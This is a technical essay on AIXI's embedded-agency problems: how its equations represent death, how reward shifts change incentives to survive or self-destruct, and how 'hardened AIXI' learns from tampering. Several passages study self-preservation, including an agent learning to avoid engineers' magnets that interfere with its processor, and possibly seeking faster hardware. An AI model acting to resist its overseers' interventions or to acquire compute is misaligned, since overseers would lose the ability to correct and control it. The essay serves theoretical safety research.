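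His general objection to patches like these is that a sound understanding of the world would give almost any agent a reason to stay alive, whatever its goals, but an artificial fear of death doesn't produce that understanding. The objection seems right for hell, which requires AIXI to believe something false. It has less force against a heat sensor, because the agent's prediction that fire will lower its reward is correct.

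### People who believe in souls

According to Wyeth, Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice. Human history offers some support for this view, since people have believed for thousands of years that the mind is separate from the body and survives it, yet have still avoided dangers such as cliffs. One commenter observed that even people who believe in supernatural souls tend to act on naturalistic beliefs, such as the belief that drugs, injuries and illness can affect how someone thinks. Another commenter, Houshalter, compared AIXI's belief that its percepts can never stop to belief in an afterlife, which Houshalter said the vast majority of people hold.

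These examples show that a mistaken theory of the mind need not lead to suicide. But traditional dualists don't believe anything like a port rule. They may think the soul goes to a better place after death, but their view of this world amounts to an instance rule, in which the mind moves the body only while the body lives. A person who wants to raise children or finish a house therefore has a reason to stay alive. AIXI would have the same kind of reason if it arrived at this version of dualism, but we can't tell from human history whether it would.

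People also have help from outside their theories. They inherit a fear of heights and a capacity for pain, and adults supervise them when they are young. Bensinger had argued that people don't drop anvils on their own heads, and Cyan replied that this kind of mistake would have maimed or killed his children if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger agreed, and said that a naturalized design may be necessary for reasoning well about changes to oneself but isn't sufficient. Gunnar Zarncke, another commenter, described the human body as a trainer that uses tricky rewards to push the developing brain towards accurate models. On that view, AIXI with a good set of pain signals would be in much the same position as people.

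The specialist adds that AIXI may not know an anvil is dangerous before dropping one, but that this is true of any learning agent. A commenter called V_V made the same point about *non-ergodic* environments, where some mistakes can never be undone. Learning by trial and error is risky there whether or not the agent has a model of itself. V_V saw no general solution except supervision or prior knowledge of the particular environment.

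Bensinger replied that no living person has experienced death, yet people predict it successfully, and evolved fears explain only part of this. People see others die and generalise to themselves. AIXI can study other minds in any amount of detail, but he thinks it has no reason to class itself with them. This is the best reason to distinguish AIXI's ignorance from a child's. A child who sees a bird hit a window learns something about heads in general, including its own, whereas AIXI learns about birds and needs a suitable output bridge before it can apply the lesson to the machine that computes its actions.

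### Damage to the computation itself

Yudkowsky claimed that AIXI can't conceive of anything changing its computation. The specialist tests this with a robot whose chip goes wrong at step 718. From then on, choosing action a_1 has the effect of a_2. AIXI still believes it chose a_1, but it sees the right arm move instead of the left and can learn what happened. An environment that swaps the actions at step 718 is computable, so AIXI's hypothesis class already contains it.

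The same method covers more drastic changes. A program with an instance rule can already have the arm hang still after an anvil crushes the processor, and another program could replace the agent's choices with those of some other controller. Each program predicts how the change would affect the agent's percepts and rewards, which is all AIXI needs to compare plans, even though neither represents the thought "my mind has changed".

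AIXI's hypotheses cannot always predict what an altered machine will do if it still computes something as difficult as AIXI. If Bensinger's memory pill erased the past hour from exact AIXI's memory, the machine would then do whatever AIXI would do with a shorter history. To predict the result in every case, a hypothesis would have to compute AIXI's choices, which no program can do.

| Change to a machine running exact AIXI | What controls the arm afterwards | Can a program in the hypothesis class predict it in every case? |
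|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps two motor wires | The chosen action, with left and right exchanged | Yes |
| An anvil crushes the processor | Nothing | Yes |
| Someone installs an ordinary computer instead | The new computer's program | Yes |
| A pill erases the past hour's memories | AIXI's choice, given a shorter history | No |

Death is thus one of the easier changes for AIXI to represent, easier than partial amnesia, because a crushed processor computes nothing. This is almost the opposite of the anvil problem, which presents death as the change AIXI is least able to represent.

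Xia suggests giving AIXI a better view of its own machine through an inner sense. A scanner could sweep across the transistors of an AIXItl and report each one's state as a 0 or a 1. Bensinger replies that AIXItl would learn to predict the scanner's reports but would still assume that its future actions will result from correct updating on its present memories. He is right about the planning formula, which assumes the best available action at every later step. But a hypothesis can predict that the chosen action won't reach the motors, so AIXI need not expect to keep succeeding.

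The formula's assumption is a bigger problem for self-improvement. If the plan already contains the best action at every later step, a better processor can't improve it. The specialist agrees that AIXI's chip needs no upgrades, because it can already compute uncomputable functions, and expects AIXI to upgrade the rest of the robot without difficulty. A real approximation would benefit from a better chip, but if it planned by AIXI's formula, it would expect a benefit only under hypotheses in which its present chip fails to deliver the actions it selects. Bensinger grants that if AIXI built computable AIs to work in its environment, it would soon learn not to build Cartesian ones. AIXI could therefore recognise the flaw in other machines and still have no reason to correct it in its own.

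Xia's last argument is that AIXI's hypothesis class must contain some program that reasons like a naturalized agent. A large enough AIXItl even contains a copy of Bensinger thinking about AIXItl. If naturalized reasoning predicts better, AIXI should come to rely on such a program. Bensinger again answers that simpler programs can match its record until the hardware changes. Running the naturalized program is therefore of little use to AIXI unless it has grounds to trust that program.

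Bensinger concedes that the mixture contains the right prediction, so the remaining dispute is about whether AIXI would give it enough weight. He argues that it would not, because simpler rivals always exist, but he doesn't estimate how much weight those rivals would have or what they would predict. Some predict that a crushed robot will fly and others that it will lie still, and AIXI's choice depends on their relative weights. His criticism therefore establishes that AIXI's definition doesn't guarantee self-protection. Yudkowsky's stronger prediction, that AIXI will at some point drop the anvil, would require showing that hypotheses predicting a good outcome outweigh those predicting a bad one, and neither he nor Bensinger has shown this.

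## How AIXI's equations represent death

Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities AIXI gives to all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing amount as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, the missing probability is

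```
L(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a)
```

Suppose that after some action, ν gives probability 0.5 to percept x, 0.3 to percept y and zero to every other percept. Then L is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. On this interpretation, the agent dies at step t if the environment returns no percept after its action. A policy chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so an agent that receives no percept can never act again.

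The definition of death as a semimeasure's missing probability is very general. Any series of death probabilities exactly matches the missing probabilities of infinitely many semimeasures. The definition doesn't include the causes of death or the agent's machine.

### Death as a state with zero reward

Death can also be a state that the agent never leaves, in which the environment returns a special death percept at every step, whatever the agent does. Martin and colleagues prove when this version is equivalent to the other one. One of the AIXI specialists who commented on Bensinger's posts had informally suggested something similar.

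An environment μ with missing probability can be converted into a second environment, μ′, whose probabilities add up to 1. μ′ gives every ordinary percept the same probability as μ does and assigns the missing probability to a death percept, which carries a reward of 0 and then repeats forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* likewise completes a distribution by giving the missing probability to an extra symbol.

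Every policy has the same value in μ and μ′. The repaired version of AIXI's formula adds up reward one step at a time, so a percept that never arrives adds nothing to the sum. The death percept also adds nothing, because its probability is multiplied by a reward of 0. AIXI therefore acts as if death gave a reward of 0 forever, although its definition doesn't explicitly assign death that reward.

Hutter's original formula treats death differently because it leaves out reward earned before the percepts stop. Leike and Hutter illustrate this with an environment that offers two actions. One gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, followed by zeros forever. The original formula assigns the first action a value of 0, so an agent using it chooses the second. The results below all use the repaired formula.

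### What happens when every reward shifts

Martin and colleagues start with AIμ, an agent that already knows the true environment μ. They assume it always has at least one action whose value isn't 0. If rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If rewards are bounded and always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Both proofs use the fact that death has a value of exactly 0, which is less than any positive value and more than any negative one.

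The size of the rewards matters as well as their sign. In an invented example, a robot can survive for at most 10 steps. It can sort parcels for all 10 steps and receive a reward of 0.3 per step, tend a furnace and receive 0.8 per step until the furnace destroys it after 3 steps, or jump into the furnace immediately.

| Plan | Steps lived | Total reward | Total if every reward falls by 0.1 | Total if every reward falls by 1 | Total if every reward falls by 1, including death's |
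|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort parcels | 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| Tend the furnace | 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.6 |
| Jump in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10.0 |

With the original rewards, the robot sorts parcels. Lowering every reward by 0.1 makes it choose the furnace job, although all its rewards are still positive. This is consistent with the theorem about non-negative rewards, which covers only death that is certain and immediate. Lowering every reward by 1 reverses the original ranking of the plans, so jumping into the furnace becomes the best one.

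Adding a constant c to every reward changes the value of a plan as follows:

```
new value = old value + c × expected number of steps lived
```

Raising or lowering every reward by the same amount doesn't change how an immortal agent ranks its plans, because it lives the same number of steps under each one. A mortal agent may live longer under some plans than others, so if the reward for being dead stays at 0, raising the other rewards favours longer lives and lowering them favours shorter ones. In the last column, the reward for being dead falls with the others, so every plan loses 10 and the ranking doesn't change. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves a mortal agent's ranking, because the reward for being dead is still 0.

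Hutter suggested in 2012 that AIXI would probably kill itself if its upbringing led it to expect heaven (maximal reward forever), but probably not if it expected hell (minimal reward forever). By these definitions, a history that ends, which is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 from then on, is hell when rewards range from 0 to 1 and heaven when they range from −1 to 0.

Designers of ordinary reinforcement learners face the same problem whenever a task can end early. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends adjusting the value of the final state to suit the task, lowering it if rewards are positive and the agent should keep going, and raising it if rewards are negative and the agent should finish quickly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers rewards inferred from people's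 preferences, which may leave a constant undetermined. That constant can decide whether ending the task looks desirable. The proposed remedy is a permanent final state with a reward of 0. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that this assumes people consider the time after the task worthless, which may be wrong if finishing frees the agent for other rewarding work.

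### Why survival makes AIXI more confident

AIXI doesn't know the true environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment μ with a safe counterpart, μ_norm, which rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1 at every step:

```
μ_norm(e | h, a) = μ(e | h, a) ÷ Σ_e′ μ(e′ | h, a)
```

This procedure is called *Solomonoff normalisation*. In the earlier example, it changes the probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.625 and 0.375. The safe counterpart keeps the relative probabilities of the percepts and removes the chance of death.

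Each time the agent survives a risk of death, Bayes' rule moves weight from μ to μ_norm. Suppose μ has a 1% chance of death at every step and both environments start with equal weight. At each step, the agent is 0.99 times as likely to receive a percept under μ as under μ_norm. After 100 steps, μ has 0.99^100, or about 0.37, times the weight of μ_norm, and after 500 steps about 0.007 times. The ratio can never rise, because only the agent's death would favour μ, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

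Martin and colleagues also prove that if μ is computable, AIXI's estimate of the probability of dying at the next step tends to 0 as the agent keeps surviving, whatever the true probability is. This limit has little relevance to a world where the risk stays at 1%, because no agent there survives forever, so the steady shift in weight matters more.

#### Sound inference or selection effect

Martin and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect, since AIXI sees only histories in which it is still alive. But AIXI's calculation takes this selection into account. If 1,000 robots start in the risky world and 1,000 in the safe one, about 366 of the first group and all of the second are still running after 100 steps, so about 27% of the survivors are in the risky world. A surviving robot that started with equal weights on the two worlds would now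 give the risky world a probability of about 27%, which matches the proportion of survivors there.

The inference is therefore sound if the prior weights are reasonable. It also rarely goes badly wrong. At a 1% risk of death per step, an agent has to survive about 690 steps before its survival shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 1,000, and only one agent in 1,000 would survive that long.

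There are still two reasons to worry. AIXI's prior weights come from program length, so they needn't match how common dangerous worlds are. And the 366 survivors in the risky world are all more confident than when they started, although their risk hasn't changed. Watching other robots die wouldn't correct them, because μ and μ_norm assign the same relative probabilities to everything a survivor can see. For example, the longer Bensinger's climber-rescuing robot worked safely at the edge of a cliff, the less dangerous the edge would seem to it.

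In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, means certain death. AIXI never jumps, so it never observes anything that would distinguish a world where the jump is deadly from one where it would survive, and the relative weights of the two worlds stay the same. AIXI becomes certain that it will live forever given the actions it takes, but it can still believe that a jump would kill it.

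### Other interpretations of the missing probability

The missing probability need not represent death. A program that stops producing percepts could be a model that makes no further predictions about a world that continues. Wyeth and Hutter write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's chance of dying. Wyeth repeats this doubt in *AIXI with general utility functions*, his summary of that work.

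If the gap is only a lack of predictions, one option is to normalise AIXI's whole mixture, so that the programs still making predictions share the missing probability. The agent then gives death in this sense a probability of 0, and shifting the rewards doesn't change its choices. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that Solomonoff's normalised prior is never smaller than the original and so predicts just as well.

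Normalising the prior can even help prediction. Suppose an adversary chooses every other bit of a sequence, and each remaining bit repeats the one before it. Wyeth and Hutter report that the unnormalised predictor can fail to learn this simple rule, while the normalised one always learns it. However, the normalised prior is harder to approximate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that it is limit computable but not lower semicomputable.

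The other option is to treat the gap as complete ignorance. In the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the missing 0.2 could belong to either percept or be split between them, so the true probabilities could lie anywhere from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5. Statisticians call such a range of distributions a *credal set*. The agent values each plan by the least favourable distribution in the set, using a formula called the Choquet integral.

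If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. Every plan then has the same value as under the death interpretation, so AIXI with rewards from 0 to 1 acts identically under both interpretations. The interpretations can differ when 0 isn't a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a probability of 1/2 of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2^−t.

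| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always choosing action 1 | Value of always choosing action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the lowest possible reward (1) afterwards | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalised away | 1 | 2 |

Only the death interpretation favours the safe action. Worst-case reasoning also removes the effect of shifting rewards. If the reward range changes from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], the worst continuation gives a reward of −1 forever instead of 0, so the value of every plan falls by the same amount and the agent has no new reason to seek an ending.

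However, Wyeth and Hutter don't think ignorance alone justifies pessimism, and they suggest looking for a normalisation with a better philosophical basis. Their main aim is to let AIXI pursue goals other than reward by assigning a utility to each possible history. A designer who accepts the death interpretation must then also explicitly choose a utility for every history that ends, whereas AIXI's standard formula sets the value of death to 0 by default.

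### Linking the end of percepts to a machine

Even if the missing probability does represent death, AIXI still needs a reason to connect it with damage to its own computer. Some programs in the hypothesis class make the connection. For example, a program with an instance rule could contain one more instruction:

```
if no working machine fits description D: stop
```

This program predicts that the percepts will end when something crushes the last processor, so its missing probability is then 1. The same program without the instruction and a program with a port rule both predict that the percepts will continue, so their missing probability stays at 0, although all three programs describe the same crushed processor.

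Suppose the robot has 100 steps left. It receives a reward of 0.5 per step while it can act, and would receive 0.1 per step if it could only watch. The table shows how destroying its processor would change its expected total reward under each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Change with rewards from 0 to 1 | Change after subtracting 1 from every reward |
|---|---|---|
| Port rule | 0 | 0 |
| Instance rule, percepts continue | −40 | −40 |
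| Instance rule, percepts stop | −50 | +50 |

Shifting the reward range changes the agent's incentives only under the hypothesis that its percepts stop. If the agent expects to keep receiving percepts after it loses its processor, but to have no control over what happens, it has the same reason to protect the processor in either range.

AIXI's percepts have never stopped, so its experience gives it no direct evidence about what would stop them. Programs that predicted an earlier end have been ruled out, and the remaining ones differ in which untried event they treat as fatal. One program might include a clause that ends the percepts when an anvil crushes the processor, and another a clause that ends them when someone paints it blue. If the two clauses are equally long, AIXI considers the paint as likely to be fatal as the anvil. A clause that ends the percepts after an entirely black image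 could be shorter than either, so AIXI might at first consider a towel over its camera more dangerous than both. It could safely test the towel and the paint, but testing the anvil would destroy it.

A program that already checks for a working processor can add the stop instruction with little extra code, which gives damage some advantage over paint. The size of that advantage depends on whether AIXI has already adopted an instance rule, which the theorems about death don't address.

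AIXI has a better-supported reason to avoid an anvil that would flatten the whole robot, because it can learn that a crushed reward receiver sends zero volts. If zero volts means a reward of 0, then by the equivalence theorem this outcome is exactly as bad as death, even if no program stops.

The same equivalence causes trouble for a safety measure that Martin and colleagues tentatively propose, which is to give an agent negative rewards so that it destroys itself as soon as it is able to, before it can improve itself into a threat. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and would need a safe way to end its existence. But the agent might not destroy its machine at all. If zero volts means a reward of 0, cutting the reward wire would be as good for the agent as death, and it could leave its processor running. Under a port rule, the agent wouldn't recognize crushing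 the processor as a way to die.

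## How tampering can teach an agent that its machine matters

Damage that an agent survives can be evidence against a port rule. For example, engineers might hold a magnet to the agent's processor and make its arm go right although the agent chose left. Whether AIXI can use this evidence depends on how it treats past actions that it would not have chosen, which its definition leaves open.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, represents this kind of interference by a function f, which can depend on everything that has happened so far:

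```
f(a′ | h′, a) = probability that the machine carries out a′ when the policy selects a
```

Here h′ is the history up to that point, written with the actions the machine carried out. Action corruption means that a′ differs from a. For an intact machine, f gives probability 1 to a′ = a. If someone swaps two motor wires, f turns every left into a right. After an anvil has crushed the processor, f gives probability 1 to "no movement", whatever the policy would have selected. f is part of the output bridge because it specifies what happens to an action between the agent's choice and its effect on the world.

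### Histories that AIXI would never produce

A policy can be written as a table that lists one action for each possible history. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward over its whole lifetime. Suppose its first action is L. The rows for histories that begin with R are then never used, so they don't affect the expected reward, and the policy would be optimal whatever actions they contained. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge in a footnote that the condition on AIXI's choices may be ignored off-policy, meaning after a history that AIXI's own choices could not have produced.

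Without tampering, these rows don't matter. But if a magnet turns the first L into an R, the agent needs an action for the second step, and defining AIXI as the best policy doesn't supply one. Hutter had always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on itself. Wyeth disagreed for some time before they discovered that they had been filling in these rows differently.

The simplest way to fill them in is to apply AIXI's planning formula to the history as it stands, including the R. The repaired, step-by-step formula already does this, because it gives a value for any history. Wyeth compares the resulting agent to someone who watches from an armchair while a friend plays a video game badly, seeing both the buttons and the screen, and then takes over the controller. The friend's poor moves are no evidence about the game's rules.

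This agent learns from the percept that followed R. It doesn't learn that its policy selected L and its machine carried out R, because its history records R and not L. The environments in its hypothesis class assign no probability to actions, so an action that AIXI would never have chosen can't lower the weight of any of them.

What ordinary AIXI can learn from interference depends on where in the machine it happens. If someone swaps the wires between the processor and the motors, the agent's history records "left" while the camera shows the arm going right. AIXI can learn from this mismatch, as in the AIXI specialist's example of a chip that goes wrong at step 718. If radiation flips a bit inside the processor before the machine records its action, the history records "right" and the camera shows the arm going right, so there is no mismatch to learn from.

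### Recomputing the past

Wyeth and Hutter's alternative ignores the recorded actions. At each step, the agent works out what it would have chosen at every earlier step and puts those choices in its history instead:

```
start with an empty history h
for each past step i, from the first to the most recent:
    a*_i = the action AIXI takes after h
    add a*_i and the real percept e_i to the end of h
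select the action AIXI takes after h
```

In the example with the magnet, the first percept shows the arm going right. The plain version's history is "R, then a picture of the arm going right", which a simple port rule predicts. The recomputed history is "L, then a picture of the arm going right". A simple port rule gives that picture a low probability, so Bayes' rule moves weight to environments in which something can interfere with the agent's actions.

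Wyeth now calls this version *hardened AIXI*, after the hardening of electronics against radiation. It needs a fixed rule for breaking ties between equally good actions, since otherwise the recomputation might not reproduce the original choice. It also takes about t times as long to run at step t. Wyeth argues that it is still no harder to approximate in principle, because once an approximation has settled on the right first action, it can settle on the right second action, and so on up to the present.

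Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, had already noted that a deterministic agent needs no record of its past actions because it can recompute them from its observations, but he used this only to simplify his notation. As long as nobody tampers with the machine, the recomputed actions match the recorded ones, and the plain and hardened versions of AIXI behave identically.

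Throwing away the record loses little information if the agent can see or hear itself act, because its percepts then show what the machine did. Wyeth suspects that people are closer to the hardened version. They remember percepts, such as hearing their own words and seeing their hands pick things up, but have much more trouble finding a separate memory of the choices that came before. He calls this argument far from rigorous.

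### A robot in a radioactive room

Wyeth credits Samuel Alexander with a simple example of action corruption. A robot has to clean up the site of a nuclear disaster, where the radiation in some rooms is strong enough to flip bits and make the robot misbehave. Wyeth expects ordinary AIXI to keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. In the room, the robot sorts waste into two bins and gets a reward of 1 for the left bin, which is correct, and 0 for the right. Radiation flips the robot's action 40% of the time, before the machine records it. The robot can also work in a corridor, which has no radiation and gives a reward of 0.8 per step. Suppose the engineers first assign the robot to the room for 100 steps, the policy selects "left" every time, and the radiation flips exactly 40 of these actions. The table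 leaves out the prior's small remaining influence.

| | Plain version | Hardened version |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in its history | left 60 times, right 40 times | left 100 times |
| Rewards that followed | left always paid 1, right always paid 0 | left paid 1 in 60 cases and 0 in 40 |
| Expected reward per step in the room | 1 | 0.6 |
| Expected reward per step in the corridor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Where it goes next | the room | the corridor |
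| Average reward it then earns per step | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The plain version correctly predicts the reward for either bin once it knows which one the waste went into. Its mistake is about what it will do in the room. More time there will not correct this, because AIXI's guarantee about on-policy predictions covers percepts, given the actions in the history, and nothing in its mixture predicts its actions.

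The hardened version doesn't need to know that the radiation acts on its processor. It only has to notice that selecting "left" in this room works 60% of the time. Once it has learned how often the radiation flips its actions, it can also exploit a flip that is reliable enough:

| Chance of a flip | Average reward of the plain version | What the hardened version does | Average reward of the hardened version |
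|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | stays in the room and selects left | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0.6 | works in the corridor | 0.8 |
| 70% | 0.3 | works in the corridor | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.1 | stays in the room and selects right | 0.9 |

In the last row, the hardened version selects the wrong bin on purpose because the radiation will usually correct the choice. Self-reflective AIXI, a later variant that predicts its own actions, would not do this. Wyeth explains that even if something always swaps two actions, this agent selects the one it wants the machine to carry out.

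### Why the hardened version copes with tampering

Wyeth proved that this result holds for action corruption in general. The theorem compares two situations. In the first, hardened AIXI acts in an environment μ while f corrupts its actions. In the second, nothing touches the machine of ordinary AIXI, but the corruption is part of the environment. This second environment, μ^f, receives the selected action, passes it through f, and then responds as μ would to the result:

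```
μ^f(e_1:t || a_1:t) = Σ_{a′_1:t} μ(e_1:t || a′_1:t) · Π_i f(a′_i | h′_i, a_i)
```

The product on the right is the probability that the machine turns the selected actions a_1 to a_t into the actions a′_1 to a′_t, where h′_i is the history before step i. The factor before it is the probability that μ then returns the percepts e_1 to e_t. The sum covers every sequence of actions the machine might have carried out. For one step in the radioactive room, the probability of a reward of 1 after selecting "left" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

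According to the theorem, the two agents have the same expected reward:

```
value of hardened AIXI in μ, with its actions corrupted by f  =  value of ordinary AIXI in μ^f
```

The proof follows one sequence of percepts through both situations. Hardened AIXI's selected actions depend only on the percepts, so a given sequence e_1 to e_t fixes them as a*_1 to a*_t, whatever the machine did. The probability that the machine carries out a′_1 to a′_t and the agent receives these percepts is therefore

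```
μ(e_1:t || a′_1:t) · Π_i f(a′_i | h′_i, a*_i)
```

Summing this over all the actions the machine might have carried out gives μ^f(e_1:t || a*_1:t), by the definition of μ^f. Ordinary AIXI in μ^f selects the same actions a*_1 to a*_t after these percepts, so it receives those percepts with the same probability. This is true of every percept sequence, and percepts include rewards, so the expected rewards are equal.

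The first step of the proof would fail for the plain version, because that version's later choices depend on which actions the machine carried out earlier. The percepts alone don't determine those choices, so the terms of the sum no longer share one sequence of selected actions.

Wyeth takes the theorem to show that hardened AIXI deals optimally with any computable corruption. If μ is in the hypothesis class and f is computable, μ^f is also in the class, so the usual guarantee about on-policy predictions applies. Hardened AIXI also has ordinary AIXI's weaknesses in μ^f, so too little exploration or an unlucky prior could keep it from ever learning how f works.

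The restriction to computable corruption also matters. The recomputation runs on the machine being tampered with, and the theorem counts any resulting error as part of f. If radiation erases an hour of stored percepts, as Bensinger's memory pill would, the equation between the two values still holds, but no program can predict the result in every case. μ^f is then outside the hypothesis class, so ordinary AIXI is not guaranteed to do well in it.

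### Ordinary learning algorithms

Algorithms that run on real computers divide in a similar way. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained several of them in a small grid world where an agent walks to a goal and can drink whisky on the way for a small reward. After the agent drinks, random moves often replace the ones it selects, which makes the goal harder to reach.

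After 100 million training steps, an algorithm called Q-learning headed for the whisky. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action leads to in each situation, and when it updates an estimate, it assumes that the agent will take the best available action next. AIXI's formula makes the same assumption. An evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward, avoided the whisky.

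A third algorithm, Sarsa, also builds its estimates from the next action, and its behavior depended on which action counted as next. The agent drank the whisky when this was the action its policy would select, and avoided the whisky when this was the action the machine carried out.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nothing altered its actions, provided it keeps trying every action in every situation. They conclude that such a policy will not detect or avoid damage to itself. To fix this, they suggest letting the algorithm observe each action before the alteration instead of after it. The alteration then becomes part of how the world responds, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. This works only if the alteration depends on what the policy does in the current situation and not on the rest of the policy.

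Replacing μ with μ^f does the same thing for AIXI. The remedy for Q-learning requires a trustworthy record of the actions the policy selected, but the whisky or the radiation might damage that record too. Hardened AIXI reconstructs the record from its percepts.

### From a magnet to an anvil

Wyeth argues informally that hardened AIXI would avoid an anvil, though the theorem doesn't prove this. The agent has never encountered an anvil, so it must extend what it learned from mild interference to its own destruction. In Wyeth's scenario, before engineers give the agent powerful motors, they show it plenty of data about the outside world and tamper with its processor in ways that do no lasting harm. The tampering follows the laws of physics, so as the agent learns physics, it gives more weight to environments μ^f in which f describes the physics of its own hardware. In those environments, an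 anvil might corrupt its actions permanently, perhaps with a reward of 0 from then on, so the agent would strongly prefer to avoid it.

This argument has a gap that program lengths can help to fill. After a test with a magnet, the agent could adopt a physical account of its processor, or it could keep its port rule and add an exception for magnets. Suppose the physical account takes 200 bits on top of the rest of the physics, and each exception takes 10 bits. (Both figures are invented.) If both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen, then after n different kinds of tampering

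```
odds of the physical account against the list of exceptions = 2^(10n − 200)
```

The odds are even after 20 kinds of tampering, and after 30 they favour the physical account by about 10^30 to 1. Repeating the magnet test a thousand times would not help, because a single exception covers all the repetitions. The engineers would do better to vary their methods, for example by heating the chip, lowering its voltage and disconnecting parts of its memory.

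These experiments can't refute the hypothesis that total destruction restores the agent's control, which Bensinger compared to belief in an immortal soul. But that hypothesis now needs extra code on top of the physical account, which lowers its weight. Before the tampering, the hypothesis that the processor matters was the one that needed extra code. Varied tampering can therefore teach an agent with a single machine that the machine matters, as an accident to a copy did for an agent with several machines.

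Wyeth's argument rests on three premises:

- *Training comes first.* Until the engineers have done their experiments, hardened AIXI has no more reason to protect its processor than the plain version has. They would have to keep it from damaging itself in the meantime, and Wyeth thinks that pain-like signals would be a sensible precaution.
- *The machine runs a very good approximation of AIXI.* The agent has to reconstruct its past choices accurately, or it will see corruption where there was none.
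- *The physics of interference is simple.* The description of f must be short for an agent that already knows the physics of the outside world.

The third premise is more plausible for an anvil than for radiation. A rough idea of how circuits work is enough to predict that a crushed processor will send no signals, whereas predicting how one flipped bit will affect an agent's behaviour may require a detailed model of its software.

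If all this works, the agent will try to avoid the engineers' magnets as well as anvils, since both can make its machine carry out worse actions than the ones the agent selected.

#### Whether the agent would stop believing in its own choices

Tampering might seem to risk teaching the agent that its choices never have any effect, as Christiano feared. If physics determines what the machine does while someone is interfering with it, physics presumably does so the rest of the time as well.

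Wyeth expects hypotheses to gain weight if they say the agent controls the arm when its machine is intact and loses some control when something disturbs the machine. While nobody is tampering with the machine, the recomputed actions always match what the arm does. Predicting the same movements from physics is very difficult, because no program in the hypothesis class can compute AIXI's choices in every case.

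This reply is strongest for exact AIXI, since a computable approximation with a short description is still open to Christiano's argument.

### The Heating Up game

Soares had earlier proposed a different test of whether an agent understands that it runs on a machine, called the Heating Up game. The agent faces a box with ten prizes. Action P takes one prize and gives a reward of 1. Action X cracks the box open and gives a reward of 10, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, a function that is easy to compute and extremely hard to undo. The box also contains a thermometer. If the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys all the prizes and the reward is 0, whatever the agent does.

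Soares argues that no environment in AIXI's hypothesis class captures this game, because an environment receives only the agent's actions. If two machines both send X, one after a long, hot calculation and the other because its designers had stored the answer, the box should reward them differently. An environment that receives only their identical actions cannot do this.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015), a reader called benjyhirsch asked why the agent couldn't have heat sensors whose readings formed part of its percepts, and so learn from experience which of its actions lead to heat. Soares, who posts as So8res, agreed that an agent that scores well in Hutter's setting might succeed if it had a channel for heat. But he thought AIXItl would almost certainly fail, because it can't consider limiting its computation for a few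 steps.

Wyeth doesn't think the game is a good example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations its hardware runs, it will learn how those calculations affect the thermometer, as it would learn any other regularity. It might then settle for one prize, or look for a way to reverse the hash slowly enough to stay cool. If it can't control its calculations, the game is unfair to it. Even then, it could predict from experience of similar situations that it will heat up.

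The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Soares is right that the formal setting leaves out heat that doesn't depend on the agent's actions, and AIXItl can't choose to reduce its workload. But a designer could add "start a long calculation" to the agent's actions, and the heat would then follow from an action like any other effect. Failing the game may show only that the designers gave the agent no control over its workload.

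Wyeth suggests a harder version, in which the heat makes the agent's own hardware fail, so that it carries out actions it didn't intend. He agrees that AIXI would not learn to expect these failures, because it plans its decisions rather than predicting them. The situation is like the radioactive room, except that the agent's own calculations cause the interference. Hardened AIXI could learn that its actions go wrong after long calculations, which would give it a reason to run shorter ones if it were free to do so.

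### What hardened AIXI may fail to learn

The first limit Wyeth admits concerns computing power. A real machine only approximates AIXI's choice of actions, and the approximation improves with more computation. Suppose the machine selected "right" yesterday because it had little time to compute. Today it has a faster processor, recomputes yesterday's choice and gets "left". The camera had shown the arm going right, so yesterday's poor choice now looks like a corrupted action. If such mismatches become rarer with faster hardware, the agent might conclude that more computing power protects it from corruption, and start to seek faster hardware.

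Wyeth has not been able to prove that it would. An approximation may change its answer about the same past choice several times before it settles, and he doesn't know what the agent would learn in the meantime. A reader of his argument added that an agent can study the effects of losing computing power more easily than those of a large upgrade, since it can't easily predict what a much more capable version of itself would achieve. Wyeth agreed that the question is open.

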